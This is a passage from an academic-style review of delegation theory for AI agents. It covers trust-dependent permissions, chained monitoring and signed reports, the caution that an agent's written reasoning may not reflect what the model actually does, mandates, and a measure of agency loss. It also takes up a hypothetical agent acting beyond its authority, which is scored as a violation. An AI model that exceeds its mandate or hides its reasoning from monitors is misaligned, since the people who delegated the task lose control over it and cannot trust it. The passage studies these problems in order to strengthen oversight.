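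In their approach to specification, if a result is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the client should keep dividing the task until each part can be verified. Suppose Anna wants a quiet hotel. Quietness is hard to check from a distance, so she might ask for a hotel at least 200 metres from a main road with rooms facing a courtyard. Ben can meet both conditions and still find her a hotel with thin walls. The rule makes failures easier to detect, but it can turn an open task into several nearly closed ones. This works against Castelfranchi and Falcone's main reason for open delegation, which is that the client often doesn't know enough to specify the task.

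Tomašev and colleagues want authority to vary with trust. An agent with a poor record would face spending caps and compulsory oversight, while one with a good record could work with little intervention. For risky work, an agent would have permissions only during the task, and the system would withdraw them at once if the agent's reputation suddenly fell. This resembles Armesto and Kolb's delegation envelope, with a boundary that moves as trust changes.

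Falcone and Castelfranchi's discussion of monitoring is mainly about who checks the work, while Tomašev and colleagues also consider what the checker looks at. A client can inspect only the outcome or also follow the process, and can ask for reports or infer progress from changes in, for example, a shared folder. Some clients can also read an AI agent's written reasoning, though Tomašev and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match what happens inside the model.

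They propose that each agent in a chain of delegations monitor the next one and sign a report on it. If Ben passes the booking to Carla, he checks her work and reports to Anna, who has to judge only how well Ben checks. An outside body could certify his methods, but Anna would then have to rely on that body.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, from September 2026, is closer to the original theory. It credits Castelfranchi and Falcone with distinguishing levels of delegation and grounding delegation in trust. Its main addition is the "mandate", a revocable record that separates delegated agents from autonomous ones. The client creates the mandate by an act of authorisation, and it covers the goal, scope, duration, acceptable risk and any constraints.

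The agent has to translate a written mandate into its own intentions, limits and priorities. "Take care of my travel" might become an intention to watch for trips and book them, a spending cap, a ban on unconfirmed bookings and a high priority for punctuality. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that client and contractor can understand a task differently. A written mandate lets both check their interpretations against the same text.

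A mandate can also last beyond a single task, which lets the agent decide when to act. In the paper's example, an assistant hears a colleague ask its user for a revised report by Friday, and the user agrees. The colleague has no authority over the assistant, so the request isn't an instruction to the assistant, but it has a standing commitment to help its user meet obligations. It sees that Friday is full, sets aside time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. It doesn't send anything, because it isn't allowed to send messages without confirmation, and it waits for a break in the conversation to mention what it has done.

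The paper limits this kind of initiative with a rule against doing more than the task needs. If two permitted actions both satisfy the request well enough, the agent shouldn't prefer the one that makes more changes, uses more resources or leaves more work behind. Under this rule, Ben shouldn't order Anna a taxi just because she might like one.

The mandate also provides a standard for measuring what the paper calls agency loss:

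L = V(b′) − V(b)

Here b is what the agent did, b′ is the best action it had authority to take, and V is the value of each action given the mandate. Suppose Anna authorises any morning train. The 7:10 is worth 90 points to her and the 9:10 is worth 70, because it may be late. If Ben books the 9:10, the loss is 20. The loss is still 20 if he chose the 9:10 because he wrongly thought the 7:10 was forbidden, since the measure uses the authority Anna actually gave him.

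Now suppose an overnight coach would be worth 95 points, but Anna has authorised only trains. If Ben books the coach, the paper treats the booking as a violation and scores it separately instead of recording a loss of −5, so a good outcome can't cancel out the breach. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, booking the coach could be critical help, and whether Ben was entitled to do it would be a further question.

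The paper is theoretical and reports no empirical results. To use the measure, somebody would have to supply the values, which the designers of a test could set beforehand. In everyday use, the evidence for them would have to come from the record of the mandate and Anna's corrections, but she may never correct Ben about a train she didn't know she could have taken.
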